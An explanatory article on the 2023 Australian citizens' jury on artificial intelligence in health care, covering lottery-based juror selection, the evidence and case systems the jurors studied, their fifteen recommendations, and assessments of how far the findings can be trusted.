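# The 2023 Australian citizens' jury on artificial intelligence in health care

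## How the jury was chosen and what it was told

In the Australian citizens' jury on artificial intelligence in health care, thirty members of the public spent eighteen days in March and April 2023 learning about medical uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and writing recommendations on them. A citizens' jury is a small, diverse group, chosen by lottery, that hears evidence on a set question, deliberates and makes recommendations. Its recommendations are not binding. Stacy Carter ran this one with Yves Saint James Aquino, Emma Frost and other researchers at the Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values, part of the University of Wollongong. They called it a "community jury" in their letters to the public. The National Health and Medical Research Council, a government funder of medical research, paid for it through a grant for a larger bioethics project, *The Algorithm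 Will See You Now*, according to the organisers' University of Wollongong webpage, *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) write in the jury's published report, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, that no nationally representative process of this kind had considered AI in health care before.

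The jury's remit, the question it had to answer, was "Under what circumstances, if any, should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health systems ..." Jurors were also to consider four further questions: which issues mattered most, how much weight to give the possible benefits, how much to give the possible harms, and what to do about algorithmic bias, the only harm mentioned by name. Algorithmic bias is systematic error in an AI system that gives some groups worse or unfair results.

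The limits came from the grant, which covered AI for diagnosis and screening. Diagnosis means working out which disease a patient has, usually after symptoms appear. Screening means testing people without symptoms for possible disease, and a positive result often leads only to more tests. Carter's team discussed the wording over several months with the expert speakers and a reference group. The group had an independent chair and included people from industry, regulation, clinical practice and consumer organisations.

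### A small public

The thirty jurors formed a mini-public, a group selected to reflect the make-up of a population and asked to judge on its behalf. In *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) set out the theory that policy should follow the informed and considered opinion of the public. Since it is impossible to brief everyone in a country and bring them together to talk, a small group learns about the issue and debates it, and its recommendations are taken to represent what everyone else would recommend given the same chance.

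Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024) give two aims for the sampling in *Supplementary methods and results*, the appendix to the jury report. Everyone in the affected community should have an equal opportunity to take part, as far as possible, and the jurors should represent the community's diversity. A random ballot of invitations serves the first aim, and selection by quota serves the second. Thirty people are too few to estimate public opinion well, which is the purpose of a pollster's random sample. If half of them favoured some use of AI, the true national figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. On this logic, a juror from a small country town is there to bring a country patient's experience into the argument, where the other jurors have to answer it, rather than to show what share of country people trust AI.

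### From 6,000 letters to 28 jurors

For earlier juries, the Wollongong centre had used market research agencies, which advertised on social media and recruited more people by telephone. This time it hired the Sortition Foundation, a not-for-profit agency that specialises in sortition, or selection by lottery. In February 2023 the Foundation posted invitations to 6,000 households drawn at random from Australia Post's address database, in proportion to the population of each state and territory. Households, rather than individuals, therefore had an equal chance of being invited, and no household could supply more than one juror.

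The letter asked readers to imagine AI that found possible dementia in hospital records or detected depression from a voice, and it warned that such systems make mistakes and often fail people who already miss out on care. It offered each juror A$1,015 (A$415 for the online part and A$600 for the weekend in Sydney), plus travel, a hotel room and meals. The team also lent computers and taught people to use Zoom. People could not serve if they were directly involved in developing or implementing AI, worked in a clinical occupation, or were unable to speak English in a group.

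Eligible replies came from 109 people, a response rate of 1.8%. The Foundation selected 31 of them. Two then declined and one replacement joined, leaving 30 jurors. Two of these took part online but could not travel to Sydney because of acute illness, so 28 jurors made the final decisions.

Losses like these can make a carefully selected jury less representative. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and those with the least education. The published profile of the Australian jury covers the thirty people who started, and in a group that small, losing two could change the profile noticeably.

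### How the lottery worked

A simple random draw of 31 jurors from the 109 volunteers would have given every volunteer the same chance, but it might well have produced an unrepresentative jury, because people who answer such letters differ from those who don't. Graduates, for example, tend to volunteer more often. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which set upper and lower limits on how many members may share a feature, so a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. This jury's targets covered gender, age, ancestry, education, state or territory, and urban, regional or rural residence.

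When few members of a group volunteer, each needs a better-than-average chance of selection for the group's quota to be filled. Quotas therefore make some inequality unavoidable, but older selection software produced far more of it than they required. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to address this, described in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (*Nature*, 2021). The Sortition Foundation, where one of the co-authors worked, had used it to select more than forty panels by June 2021.

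An invented example shows the difference. Five people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, and one person under forty and one over. Ann is a younger woman, Beth an older woman, Carl a younger man, and Dan and Ed older men. Only three pairs meet both quotas: Ann with Dan, Ann with Ed, and Beth with Carl.

The older software filled seats one at a time. Suppose it starts by tossing a coin between the two women. If Beth wins, Carl has to join her. If Ann wins, a second toss decides between Dan and Ed. Carl has a 50% chance of serving while Dan and Ed have 25% each, although the quotas don't require so wide a gap.

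LEXIMIN works with whole panels:

1. It considers the panels that satisfy every quota. Here there are three.
2. It gives each panel a probability of winning. Ariel Procaccia, another of the algorithm's designers, likens this to a lottery ticket for each possible assembly in Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. A volunteer's chance is the sum of the probabilities on all the tickets that include that volunteer.
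3. It adjusts the probabilities until the unluckiest volunteer's chance is as high as it can go, then does the same for the second unluckiest, and so on.
4. It draws one ticket, and everybody on that panel is in.

In the example, the best answer is to give each pair a one-third probability. Beth, Carl, Dan and Ed then each have a 33% chance, and Ann, who is in two of the three pairs, has a 67% chance.

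A real pool has too many possible panels for any computer to list. The program starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then finds and adds the panel that would most improve fairness, and repeats the process until no addition helps. Flanigan and colleagues proved that a small set of panels is always enough. They also compared the new program with the older one on ten real pools, and in nine of them the older program left some volunteers with a chance close to zero. For the United Kingdom's climate assembly, which drew 110 members from 1,727 volunteers, the new program raised the lowest chance from under 0.03% to 2.6% under the same quotas. In the Australian case, an equal draw would have given each of the 109 volunteers about a 28% chance, and the quotas would have pushed some above that and others below.

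Ann's 67% points to a weakness that later work has studied. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN is vulnerable to manipulation because it raises low chances without regard for high ones, so a volunteer can gain by misreporting a feature. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes instead a draw that is as random as the quotas allow. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) also points out that quotas on single features don't protect combinations of features. A panel can have the right number of women and of young people and still have too few young women.

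### Who the jurors were

The table compares the thirty jurors with the Australian population, using figures from Carter and colleagues. The row for degrees combines their undergraduate and postgraduate categories.

| Characteristic | Jurors | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 (47%) | 50.7% |
| Aged 18–24 | 4 (13%) | 10.9% |
| Aged 75 or older | 2 (7%) | 9.6% |
| British, Irish or North American ancestry | 10 (33%) | 53.0% |
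| Continental European ancestry | 3 (10%) | 19.6% |
| Asian ancestry | 4 (13%) | 17.5% |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 (3%) | 3.2% |
| Multiple ancestries, or could not pick one | 5 (17%) | 32.5% |
| University degree | 11 (37%) | 26.3% |
| Living in a major city | 20 (67%) | 72.1% |

Each juror accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so most of these gaps amount to one or two people. The match on age is close, and New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria each had about their proportional share of seats. Graduates had about three more seats than their share.

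The jury matched the population less closely on ancestry than on other characteristics. People of British, Irish or North American ancestry made up 33% of the jury but 53% of the population, a shortfall of about six jurors. Part of this gap may come from how ancestry was counted. The census lets people answer "Australian", as 30% did, and the researchers assumed that this group included both people of British or Irish descent and people of multiple ancestry. The population figures for ancestry add up to about 131%, so some people must be counted in more than one category, while each juror is counted in only one. The true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points, but its size cannot be worked out from these figures.

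### Eighteen days

The process ran from 16 March to 2 April 2023, with fifteen days online and three in Sydney. The centre's earlier juries had usually lasted two or three days and involved half as many people or fewer.

Jurors received a printed booklet before the first meeting. On the opening Thursday evening they met on Zoom, agreed ground rules and practised asking critical questions of evidence. Over the next three days they watched the first two expert talks, along with videos about four AI systems, and discussed them on a private message board. The Sunday session covered the jurors' own values and priorities, and cognitive biases, the habits of thought that lead people to misjudge evidence. Jurors also began a list of questions for the experts. They watched two more talks in the second week, and at the end of that week they named the remaining gaps in their knowledge. The researchers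 then looked for material to fill those gaps, such as systematic reviews. Every juror spent at least six hours online, and most spent much more.

The jury met in Sydney for about eighteen hours, including breaks: four on Friday 31 March, eight on Saturday and six on Sunday. Carter led the facilitation, with help from five colleagues. The facilitators alternated between small-group and whole-jury sessions, and often reshuffled the groups at random so that jurors heard different views. Observers from interested organisations, including the radiologists' professional college, attended under a written agreement meant to limit their influence.

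### The booklet and the talks

The booklet was written for people with no knowledge of AI. Jurors read that most systems for finding disease use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to new cases. Assistive AI helps a clinician to decide, while autonomous AI reaches a result without a clinician. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the Australian regulator of medicines and medical devices, has to approve AI built into a medical device. Jurors also read that in Australia in 2023 a health worker still had to make the final decision.

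Carter's team then described five possible benefits and five possible harms. AI might speed up diagnosis, free clinicians' time for patients, become more accurate than people, lower costs, and let remote general practices offer tests that would otherwise need a specialist. But it might work less well for disadvantaged groups. Clinicians might lose skills they no longer practised, or defer to a system even when they disagreed with it. Accuracy might fall outside the research setting, for instance when Australian hospitals adopted a tool developed in the United States. People using a tool at home might have no health worker to catch its errors.

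Several entries on the two lists concern the same uncertain fact. AI "may become more accurate than human diagnosis" and "may be less accurate than human healthcare workers" are both forecasts about performance. The jurors could not decide between them from the booklet, so they had to think about what evidence would settle the question.

Four experts covered these matters in more depth in recorded talks of ten to fifteen minutes each, and each reviewed the other three's drafts. Farah Magrabi, a professor of health informatics at Macquarie University, explained what AI is and how it works in health care. Katy Bell, a clinical epidemiologist at the University of Sydney, covered screening, diagnosis and what counts as good medical evidence. Ian Scott, a hospital physician and professor at the University of Queensland, discussed the potential and proven benefits. Wendy Rogers, a philosopher and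 bioethicist at Macquarie, discussed the risks and harms. The speakers also answered more than seventy written questions from the jurors and met the jury on the first day in Sydney. All four later became co-authors of the jury report.

### The four cases

To make the subject concrete, the researchers described four systems and the potential benefits and problems of each. All four were for screening, though the remit also covered diagnosis.

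Sybil predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan of the chest, with no radiologist involved. Researchers in Massachusetts built it with scans from an American screening trial. They hoped it would detect signs too small for the eye, so that treatment could start earlier, and raise fewer false alarms. Australia was considering a national lung screening programme at the time, which by one estimate would prevent over 12,000 deaths in ten years. The programme would produce more scans than radiologists could easily read. However, no clinical trial had shown that systems developed overseas would work properly on Australian patients, and clinicians might trust the output too readily. Screening can also find cancers whose discovery worries patients without benefiting them.

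The second case, Canary, was a free phone app from an American company. A user spoke for twenty seconds, software analysed features such as volume, tone and pauses, and the app returned a score for the risk of a mental health condition. It might reach people who could not get or afford an appointment, and the company claimed it detected problems before symptoms showed. But in its small print, the company told users not to rely on the app for diagnosis. Speech systems also tend to do worse with accents that are rare in their training data, and the researchers had found no evidence that the app applied Australia's quality standards for digital mental health services. A user with a worrying score might also not be able to get treatment.

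IDx-DR came with the most evidence. It photographs the retina of a person with diabetes to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. One algorithm checks that the picture is good enough, a second looks for disease, and the operator gets a result within a minute. In the early studies, it agreed with specialists on 91% of the images they judged clear, but missed retinopathy in about 13% of the images where they saw it. The company said it could train an operator in four hours and accepted legal responsibility for the system's accuracy, which made the device attractive for remote communities with few eye specialists. Regulators in the United States and the European Union had approved it, but the TGA had not. It looks for only one disease, so it would miss others that a specialist might notice. People with a stake in the company had funded or written most of the research,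 and nobody had yet shown that using the device prevented loss of sight.

The last case, CogStack, uses natural language processing, software that analyses written or spoken language, to find patterns in the typed notes, forms and scanned documents in medical records. A project in Victoria was using it to estimate how many people on the Mornington Peninsula had dementia, diagnosed or not. Later versions might identify individual patients for referral to a memory clinic, so that support could begin sooner. The disease raised more difficulties than the software. Jurors read that no proven treatment could cure or delay dementia, that some mild cases never get worse, and that the label carries stigma. A false alarm would frighten a family needlessly, and some people with a true result would rather not have known. Greater accuracy would reduce false alarms but wouldn't settle whether to tell people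 at all.

### Drafting and voting

On the Saturday in Sydney, the jurors moved between small-group conversations about benefits, harms and bias, and wrote down their views. From these they listed questions that might need a recommendation. The researchers sorted the list into draft categories, and the whole jury settled the final ones. Jurors then chose a category to work on and, in groups of four to seven, wrote the recommendations from scratch. In earlier juries, the centre had usually asked people to pick from prepared options and give reasons.

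Each draft went back to the full jury for comments, rewriting and a vote. A recommendation entered the report only if at least 24 jurors supported it. That was 80% of the original 30 jurors but 86% of the 28 present, so five opponents could block any proposal. Carter also let the jurors write about AI in health care generally, although the remit and nearly all their evidence concerned detecting disease.

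## What the jurors recommended and why

Before they drafted anything, the jurors questioned the experts at length. Carter and colleagues published a list of 114 numbered entries, some overlapping and many containing several questions. Jurors addressed 26 entries to Farah Magrabi, 12 to Katy Bell, 24 to Ian Scott and 16 to Wendy Rogers. The other 36 were general. The researchers later wrote that they had allowed too much time for this step, and that they and the experts had struggled with the number of questions.

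Many of the questions were about control. Jurors asked who decides to adopt a product, who is liable for its mistakes and who can take it off the market. One asked whether an assistive system might become autonomous in practice once its operator came to trust it. Another cited Rogers's mention of Robodebt, the Australian government's failed automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, and asked how to catch bad algorithms before their release. Jurors also challenged claims they had heard, including the claim that AI would help remote patients. One asked about people who would still have to travel hundreds of kilometres to a scanner.

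### Hopes and fears

Carter and Aquino each sorted the jurors' notes from the Saturday in Sydney into themes, then compared the results and settled their differences.

Jurors mostly hoped AI would ease the strain on the health system. They thought it could give clinicians more time for patients, lower costs and extend care to rural areas once the infrastructure was in place. They also thought it might make diagnosis faster and more accurate, and offset the biases of human clinicians. They expected better care to increase people's trust in the system. Jurors also hoped shared data would reveal new causes of disease.

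The jurors had a wider range of fears. They feared that errors could hurt patients physically and psychologically, for example when a false positive led to an unnecessary recall. Clinicians could lose skills, grow complacent or lose their jobs. Companies could keep information about their systems secret, and insurers could raise premiums. Jurors also worried about a loss of human contact and empathy, and they saw that patients who distrusted AI might miss out on care that would have helped them.

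Jurors accepted that people are biased, as AI systems are, and that bias is hard to detect or even define. Their remedies included larger and more local sets of training data, more diverse developers, regular testing and openness about a system's flaws. They also proposed complete separation from the insurance industry and prosecution for misuse of private data, but neither proposal was among the final fifteen recommendations.

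### From question to recommendation

The study's ethics approval keeps the transcripts of the jury's discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot follow the arguments. The written questions give a partial view. Two of the recommendations clearly resemble earlier written questions, although this does not prove that the questions led to the recommendations.

On the Sunday, the jury settled on recommendation 12, to "encourage and consider" free and open source software in health. Anyone may read, change and reuse the code of such software. The booklet did not propose open source software, but jurors were told in it that IDx-DR's code was patented and not public. Jurors asked Magrabi which companies were behind health AI and whether they were trustworthy. One of the general questions was whether all AI for diagnosis and screening could be open source under a public licence, and whether this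 would solve its current problems. The Saturday notes include worries about commercial secrecy.

In recommendation 12, the jurors said only that open source software should be considered, so a health department could comply by considering it and then buying a closed product. This is the weakest wording of the fifteen recommendations, but the jurors' reasons were much stronger. They wrote that the public, not private companies, should own the technology, and that Australia should avoid creating monopolies. They expected open code to expose flaws, improve security, and reduce costs and bias through collaboration. An open licence would not achieve all of this, because a company can publish its code and still own it, and without the training data, outsiders cannot tell whose records a system was trained on.

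The idea of a patient charter changed during the process. Jurors told Scott they were "very interested" in a patient checklist or charter, and one of the general questions was whether a patient charter of rights existed. They asked Magrabi whether anyone would tell patients about the use of AI in their care, and Rogers whether patients would have a choice and an information package to help them make it. The jury eventually recommended a charter for the health system as a whole (recommendation 1) and a guideline for patients on their rights (recommendation 5), which must respect their values, beliefs, choices and cultures.

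The choice to refuse AI appears only in the reasons for recommendation 5, where jurors wrote of patients "denying, accepting, or knowing alternatives to" its use. The recommendation lists "choice" without explaining what it covers. No recommendation plainly requires anyone to tell patients when AI is used, although jurors had asked about this, and patients can't refuse AI if they don't know it is being used. The recommendations also don't address whether patients should be able to keep their data out of AI analysis, which jurors had asked two of the experts about.

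Close reading of the recommendations needs some caution. Jurors had the final say over the wording, but Frost and colleagues found that nearly a third of them felt short of time. Carter and colleagues published the recommendations almost exactly as the jury supplied them and warn that the wording reflects the time available. Still, eleven of the fifteen recommendations contain the word "must", so the contrast with "encourage and consider" is hard to explain by haste alone.

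### A charter and a body to manage it

The national charter would have to cover underrepresented people, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, as well as rural and remote populations, the environment, Australian security and sovereignty, and ethics and human rights. The inclusion of sovereignty fits a series of questions about dependence on big overseas companies. One juror had asked for "Australian technology for Australians". The jurors justified the charter by saying it should respond to changing conditions and keep AI development ethical.

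An independent body would manage the charter, with members from every stakeholder group and a chair independent of both the health system and investors (recommendation 2). Jurors expected the members to have vested interests and wanted a neutral chair to balance them. They also thought the community would accept such a body more readily. Carter and colleagues describe the charter and the body together as the jury's most fundamental recommendation, and as more ambitious than a framework or code of conduct.

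In recommendation 2, the jurors gave the body a charter to manage but no powers to investigate or punish, and no process for complaints from injured members of the public, although they had asked Scott whether regulation would include these. They also did not explain how the body would work alongside the TGA.

In Recommendation 8, the jurors called for compulsory monitoring, auditing and reporting to the appropriate governing bodies, for patient safety and accountability. The reports would cover benefits as well as bad outcomes, performance and misuse. Without information on benefits, a governing body could not judge whether a system did more good than harm. The jurors did not specify who would have to report or whether the public would see the results. Carter told a Melbourne conference that the need for accountability was common to all the recommendations, according to Pulse+IT's *AI.Care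 2023* (2023).

### The standard for approval

Recommendation 10 comes closest to answering the jury's original question. Under it, an AI system would have to perform at least as well as "current standard health care practice" to be approved in Australia, and keep meeting that standard in regular checks afterwards. Jurors wanted a measurable threshold that would apply to every system. Whether a system meets that threshold can depend heavily on what it is compared with, as in the case of IDx-DR, a device that photographs the retina to look for diabetic eye disease.

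According to the booklet, the device agreed with specialists on 87% of images with retinopathy and 91% of clear ones. This example applies those rates to 1,000 people with diabetes, assuming that 100 of them have retinopathy.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 87 found | 13 missed | 100 |
| Do not have it | 81 false alarms | 819 cleared | 900 |
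| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

About half of the 168 people with a positive result have the disease. A negative result is more reliable, since only 13 of the 832 people with a negative result (1.6%) have the disease. These proportions depend on how common the disease is. In the American trial that was the source of the two figures, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 23.8% of participants had it. At that rate, about three-quarters of positive results would be correct.

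The trial cannot show whether IDx-DR meets the jury's standard. It used the readings of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin as the correct answers, so every disagreement counted as the device's mistake and no device could have outperformed the specialists. A fair test of recommendation 10 would measure both the device and ordinary Australian eye checks against such a centre.

Even a comparison with ordinary checks might give a mixed result. If ordinary checks found 80 of the 100 cases, with 40 false alarms, the device would find seven more people with the disease but would also raise 41 more false alarms. The jurors gave no rule for weighing extra cases found against extra false alarms.

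Many people, though, currently get no eye check at all. A national survey of older adults with diabetes, cited in *Diabetic Macular Oedema Guidelines*, found that 52.7% of Indigenous Australians had eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend and 26.2% had never had one. Among non-Indigenous Australians, the figures were 77.5% and 15.3%. *Telemedicine and delivery of ophthalmic care in rural and remote communities* gives lower screening rates, falling from 47% in major cities to around 30% in very remote areas.

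If a specialist who never makes a mistake sees 30% of the 1,000 people, and the disease is just as common among the rest, the specialist finds 30 of the 100 cases. A device that reached everybody would find 87. IDx-DR could therefore be less accurate than a specialist and still find nearly three times as many cases as a remote community's existing care does. The jurors did not specify whether they meant a comparison with a specialist or with existing care.

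Approving a system because it is better than nothing also has drawbacks. The 81 people with false alarms might have to travel a long way to see a specialist, and a correct result helps only those who can then get treatment. Remote patients might also end up with a machine that misses 13 cases in 100 while people in cities see specialists, which would be hard to reconcile with the jury's concern for fairness.

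Carter's account of recommendation 10, quoted in Pulse+IT, goes further than the printed wording, adding that AI systems should not "degrade the performance of the healthcare system". The University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* includes a similar condition. A device could be as accurate as clinicians and still fail this condition, for instance if it sent so many healthy people to specialists that their clinics filled up.

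### Disclosure and evidence

Jurors did not want to rely on developers for evidence, so in recommendation 13 they called for independent and unbiased assessment of the research behind health AI to verify developers' claims. They had asked Rogers whether to accept such claims or appraise them rigorously, and who should be responsible for the appraisal. They wanted the research to use data from a representative sample of Australians, but allowed overseas data where there is a good reason. Sybil's developers, who used scans from an American trial, would need either Australian results or a justification for not having them.

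Recommendation 14, the only one specifically about screening tools, is that research on them should reflect real clinical practice, follow standard trial designs and report its results openly. Carter told the Melbourne conference that the aim was to guard against hype. IDx-DR again shows how a device's results can look better than they would in a clinic. In the pivotal trial it obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants, so about 39 people in every 1,000 would get no answer. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later comparison with ophthalmologists' own examinations, found that the device was less accurate when patients without a usable image were counted. A clinic needs these lower figures because it has to deal with those patients too.

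Under recommendation 9, a developer seeking approval must give the regulator information on the system's purpose, effectiveness, training data, flaws and limits. The jurors wanted to make clear "to all involved" what the AI does and doesn't do. The requirement falls short of that aim, because nurses and patients won't see what the developer sends the regulator unless someone publishes it. Carter and colleagues point out that the TGA already evaluates training data when it regulates software as a medical device. They argue that the health system's own quality and safety processes should cover the effects on patients, clinicians and services.

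Recommendation 3 calls for continual evaluation after approval to ensure that the benefits to patients and health professionals outweigh the harms. Jurors had asked both Rogers and Scott how to weigh benefits against harms, given that a patient is likely to take a personal harm far more seriously than a researcher takes a benefit to a field of research. The jurors left that judgement to the evaluators and included no instruction to withdraw a system that fails.

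### Access and representative data

In recommendation 4, the jury declared access to AI in health care a universal right of all Australians. One juror's "biggest concern about all AI systems" was whether everyone would be able to afford and use them. The jurors knew that AI could cause harm but did not want to ban it, and they considered lack of access a harm too. They did not work out who would pay, or how to provide the equipment and staff that a remote clinic would need.

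Two jurors had reservations about recommendation 4 because they were concerned about extending rights beyond Australian citizens and residents. The recommendation refers only to "all Australians", which may or may not include foreign students and workers on temporary visas, so it is unclear whom the other jurors meant the right to cover.

The only other dissent was over recommendation 11, that training datasets "must strive to be adequately representative" of Australia's diversity. One juror objected to making mixed datasets mandatory, because specialised ones could be appropriate for people from minority groups. Population figures support the objection. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are 3.2% of the population, so a proportional set of 10,000 retinal images would include only 320 from them. A system trained on so few might not work well for them, and one trained on a larger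 set from those communities alone might do better.

Jurors had asked Rogers about an alternative, requiring the same amount of data for every group. "Adequately representative" could mean proportional shares, equal shares or enough data from each group. "Must strive" requires effort rather than a result, which leaves some room for the specialised datasets the dissenter wanted. Carter and colleagues describe the disagreement as being about how to achieve equity, a goal the jurors shared.

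The other thirteen recommendations had unanimous support. Carter and colleagues mention no draft that fell short of the required 24 votes.

### Training and public education

Recommendation 6 would require health workers to be trained in an AI system before they use it with patients, so that care stays safe and in line with the evidence. Recommendation 7 is that professional bodies "must have clear directions" on the use and intended outcomes of AI in their fields. It is unclear whether these bodies would write the directions or receive them, but the purpose was accountability for misuse. The jury's background notes give the example of AI that can identify strokes caused by a blockage in a large blood vessel but not in a small one. A doctor who didn't know this might take a negative result to mean the patient had not had a stroke.

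The jurors asked for funding only in recommendation 15, which is for a "fully funded" programme of community education. They wanted it to be part of wider teaching about digital health, to take account of differences in age, gender and ethnicity, and to involve schools. They hoped it would reduce fear, and expected people who understood AI to report breaches of the rules and hold regulators to account. But people can do this only if they know where health services are using AI, and the jury did not require anyone to disclose this.

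None of the fifteen recommendations deals with the jurors' fears about job losses, the loss of human contact or staff losing older skills. Training staff to use AI does not stop them from losing those skills. More surprisingly, no recommendation requires a person to make or check the final decision, although jurors had told Magrabi that they were very interested in how autonomous AI differs from assistive AI, and had asked Rogers whether human oversight should ever end. An autonomous system that met the standard in recommendation 10 could therefore work alone.

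## How far the jury's findings can be trusted

The jury's recommendations are a poor guide to what an informed public would want if the organisers steered the jurors or the jurors misunderstood the evidence. The Wollongong team has evaluated its own process, and the recommendations can be compared to some extent with other studies of public opinion on medical AI.

### The team's own evaluation

The Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI) is a checklist for judging a jury's quality. Frost and colleagues published it in April 2026 after trying it out on this jury. They based it on guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The checklist's 77 items cover the design of a jury, such as whether organisers used a lottery, and the jurors' experience, such as whether they listened to one another.

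The evaluators combined three sources of evidence. Jurors completed questionnaires after agreeing to take part, at the start of the Sydney weekend and at its end. Frost read transcripts of more than 30 hours of recordings, looking for behaviour on a prepared list, such as giving reasons for a view. Frost also reviewed planning documents, minutes, the observers' agreements and everything the jurors had seen. Four evaluators then discussed each item in three one-hour meetings between March and May 2025.

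They found evidence for 67 of the 77 items, but saw room for improvement in 11 of these. The jury failed three items. Another did not apply because it concerned vote-counting algorithms, which the jury did not use. The remaining six were questions for jurors that the team thought of only after the jury had ended.

The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, or from about three to 24 of the 28 jurors. Jurors' support for AI rose too. The jurors rated themselves and were not tested, but the transcripts give their ratings some backing, since jurors referred to the evidence and weighed difficult trade-offs. All the jurors felt that the group respected their opinions.

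Nearly a third of the jurors felt short of time, although they had each put in at least 24 hours. The evaluators suspect that the remit was too broad, and note that a longer process would make it harder for some people to take part. Eight jurors did not find the online message boards an easy way to communicate. Three jurors did not think everyone had an equal chance to speak, and six wrote that some people spoke more than others. The team has since changed the question about equal chances, so future jurors will be asked about "opportunities for all jurors" instead. The team reasons that people need not all speak for the same length of time, but the new wording could miss the complaint those three jurors made.

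All three failed items concern openness about who shaped the jury and its evidence:

- The team did not publish the names of the expert reference group that advised on the jury's design, which it calls an oversight.
- Nobody told the jurors who was responsible for choosing the evidence.
- The people who chose the evidence did not publicly declare any conflicts of interest.

The booklet named its writers and the four experts who reviewed it, so the gap is more about how the evidence was selected than who wrote the booklet.

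The score of 67 is less impressive than it looks, because the evaluators usually recorded only the one or two pieces of evidence that best illustrated each item. A "yes" for weighing trade-offs therefore means that some jurors weighed them, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether all jurors engaged equally with the evidence. An item could also pass despite considerable dissent, as the ones about time and the message boards did.

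The six unanswered questions are a bigger gap. They include whether the remit was biased, whether facilitators pushed jurors towards particular conclusions, whether observers interfered and whether the evidence covered everything important. The questionnaires therefore had no direct questions about the most serious ways someone might have steered the jurors.

The evaluators were not independent either. Carter had led the jury, and Frost and Aquino had helped to plan and run it. The team invited the fourth evaluator, Annette Braunack-Mayer, to give an independent view. However, the information statement for jurors, reprinted in Carter and colleagues' appendix, lists her as one of the study's four chief investigators, and the booklet credits her with sharing materials that informed its design. The team deserves credit for publishing its own failures. Still, Frost and colleagues say that the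 framework depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, and they suggest that an independent evaluator should watch future juries as they happen.

### Volunteers and a single jury

The response rate was 1.8%, so the jurors were unusual at least in being willing to take part. Carter and colleagues accept that selection bias was inevitable and that jurors may have been more civic-minded and more interested in the topic than other Australians. They reply that every juror took an active part and that the views expressed were as diverse as the jury. This is reassuring about the discussion, but it doesn't show which views were missing. Quotas don't solve the problem, because a retired electrician who volunteers for a jury on AI may think differently about it from one who ignores the invitation.

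Organisers can also take opinions into account when they select jurors. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers tried to match the 36 jurors to a national survey on how comfortable people were with fully automated decisions, and 22% of jurors were "not at all comfortable", against 26% in the survey. But most of the jurors came through a job website, which introduces its own bias. Frost and colleagues mention another objection, that selecting people by opinion treats their views as fixed before the discussion that is supposed to shape them. This objection has less force if organisers measure jurors' opinions at the start only to see how unusual they are.

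Some reviewers and audience members have asked whether anyone should trust the results of a single jury. Carter's team replies that national juries usually run only once, and that repeating the process on a limited budget would reduce its depth.

The two British juries followed the same programme with the same facilitators, and their votes were similar in three of four scenarios. They differed on the scenario about software for choosing job applicants. Manchester's jurors split evenly between three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the same one. Without the Manchester jury, it would have seemed that the public largely agreed.

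The closest thing to a repeat of the Australian jury took place in Ireland. Between September and December 2024, a patient and industry platform called IPPOSI brought together 24 people to consider AI in health care, and they made 25 recommendations. According to TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* (2025), they also called for a commissioner for AI and an independent regulator, which is similar to the independent body the Australian jury proposed. Carter and colleagues point to two earlier British processes that also called for oversight and independent evaluation, one of them a 50-person council on biometric technology that deliberated for 60 hours. These groups had different organisers and questions, so their similar conclusions about oversight are unlikely to be due to chance.

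The Australian jury's recommendations don't require human supervision of AI, whereas the Irish jurors based theirs on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans", as reported in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The Irish jurors supported the early use of low-risk tools under human supervision, according to Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025).

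### Speakers, framing and scope

The four expert speakers co-authored the jury report, so they had a stake in the result. The report describes the jurors as well informed, which is partly a judgment of the speakers' own teaching. As safeguards, the speakers checked one another's drafts, and neither of the researchers who analysed the jurors' notes had given a talk.

Jurors generally found the speakers credible and thought they represented a broad range of perspectives, but people new to a subject can't easily tell which perspectives are missing. All four speakers were academics, and none represented a patient group or a company that makes medical AI. The British juries heard from witnesses who argued openly for a position, and also from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. An independent panel of three checked all the materials for the British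 juries for bias, and the organisers gave the analysis of the discussions to colleagues who had not designed or run the juries, although one of the designers helped to refine the final themes.

Another objection is that the Wollongong team prompted jurors to think about bias. The invitation letter mentioned it. Under the remit, jurors had to consider how important other harms were, but for algorithmic bias they had to consider what should be done, which assumes that something should. Carter and colleagues later identified fairness as one of the jury's two most frequent concerns, but given this framing, the finding is weak evidence that Australians would raise fairness unprompted. The British jurors, whose question was about explanations, expressed no concern about bias when they discussed AI for diagnosing strokes.

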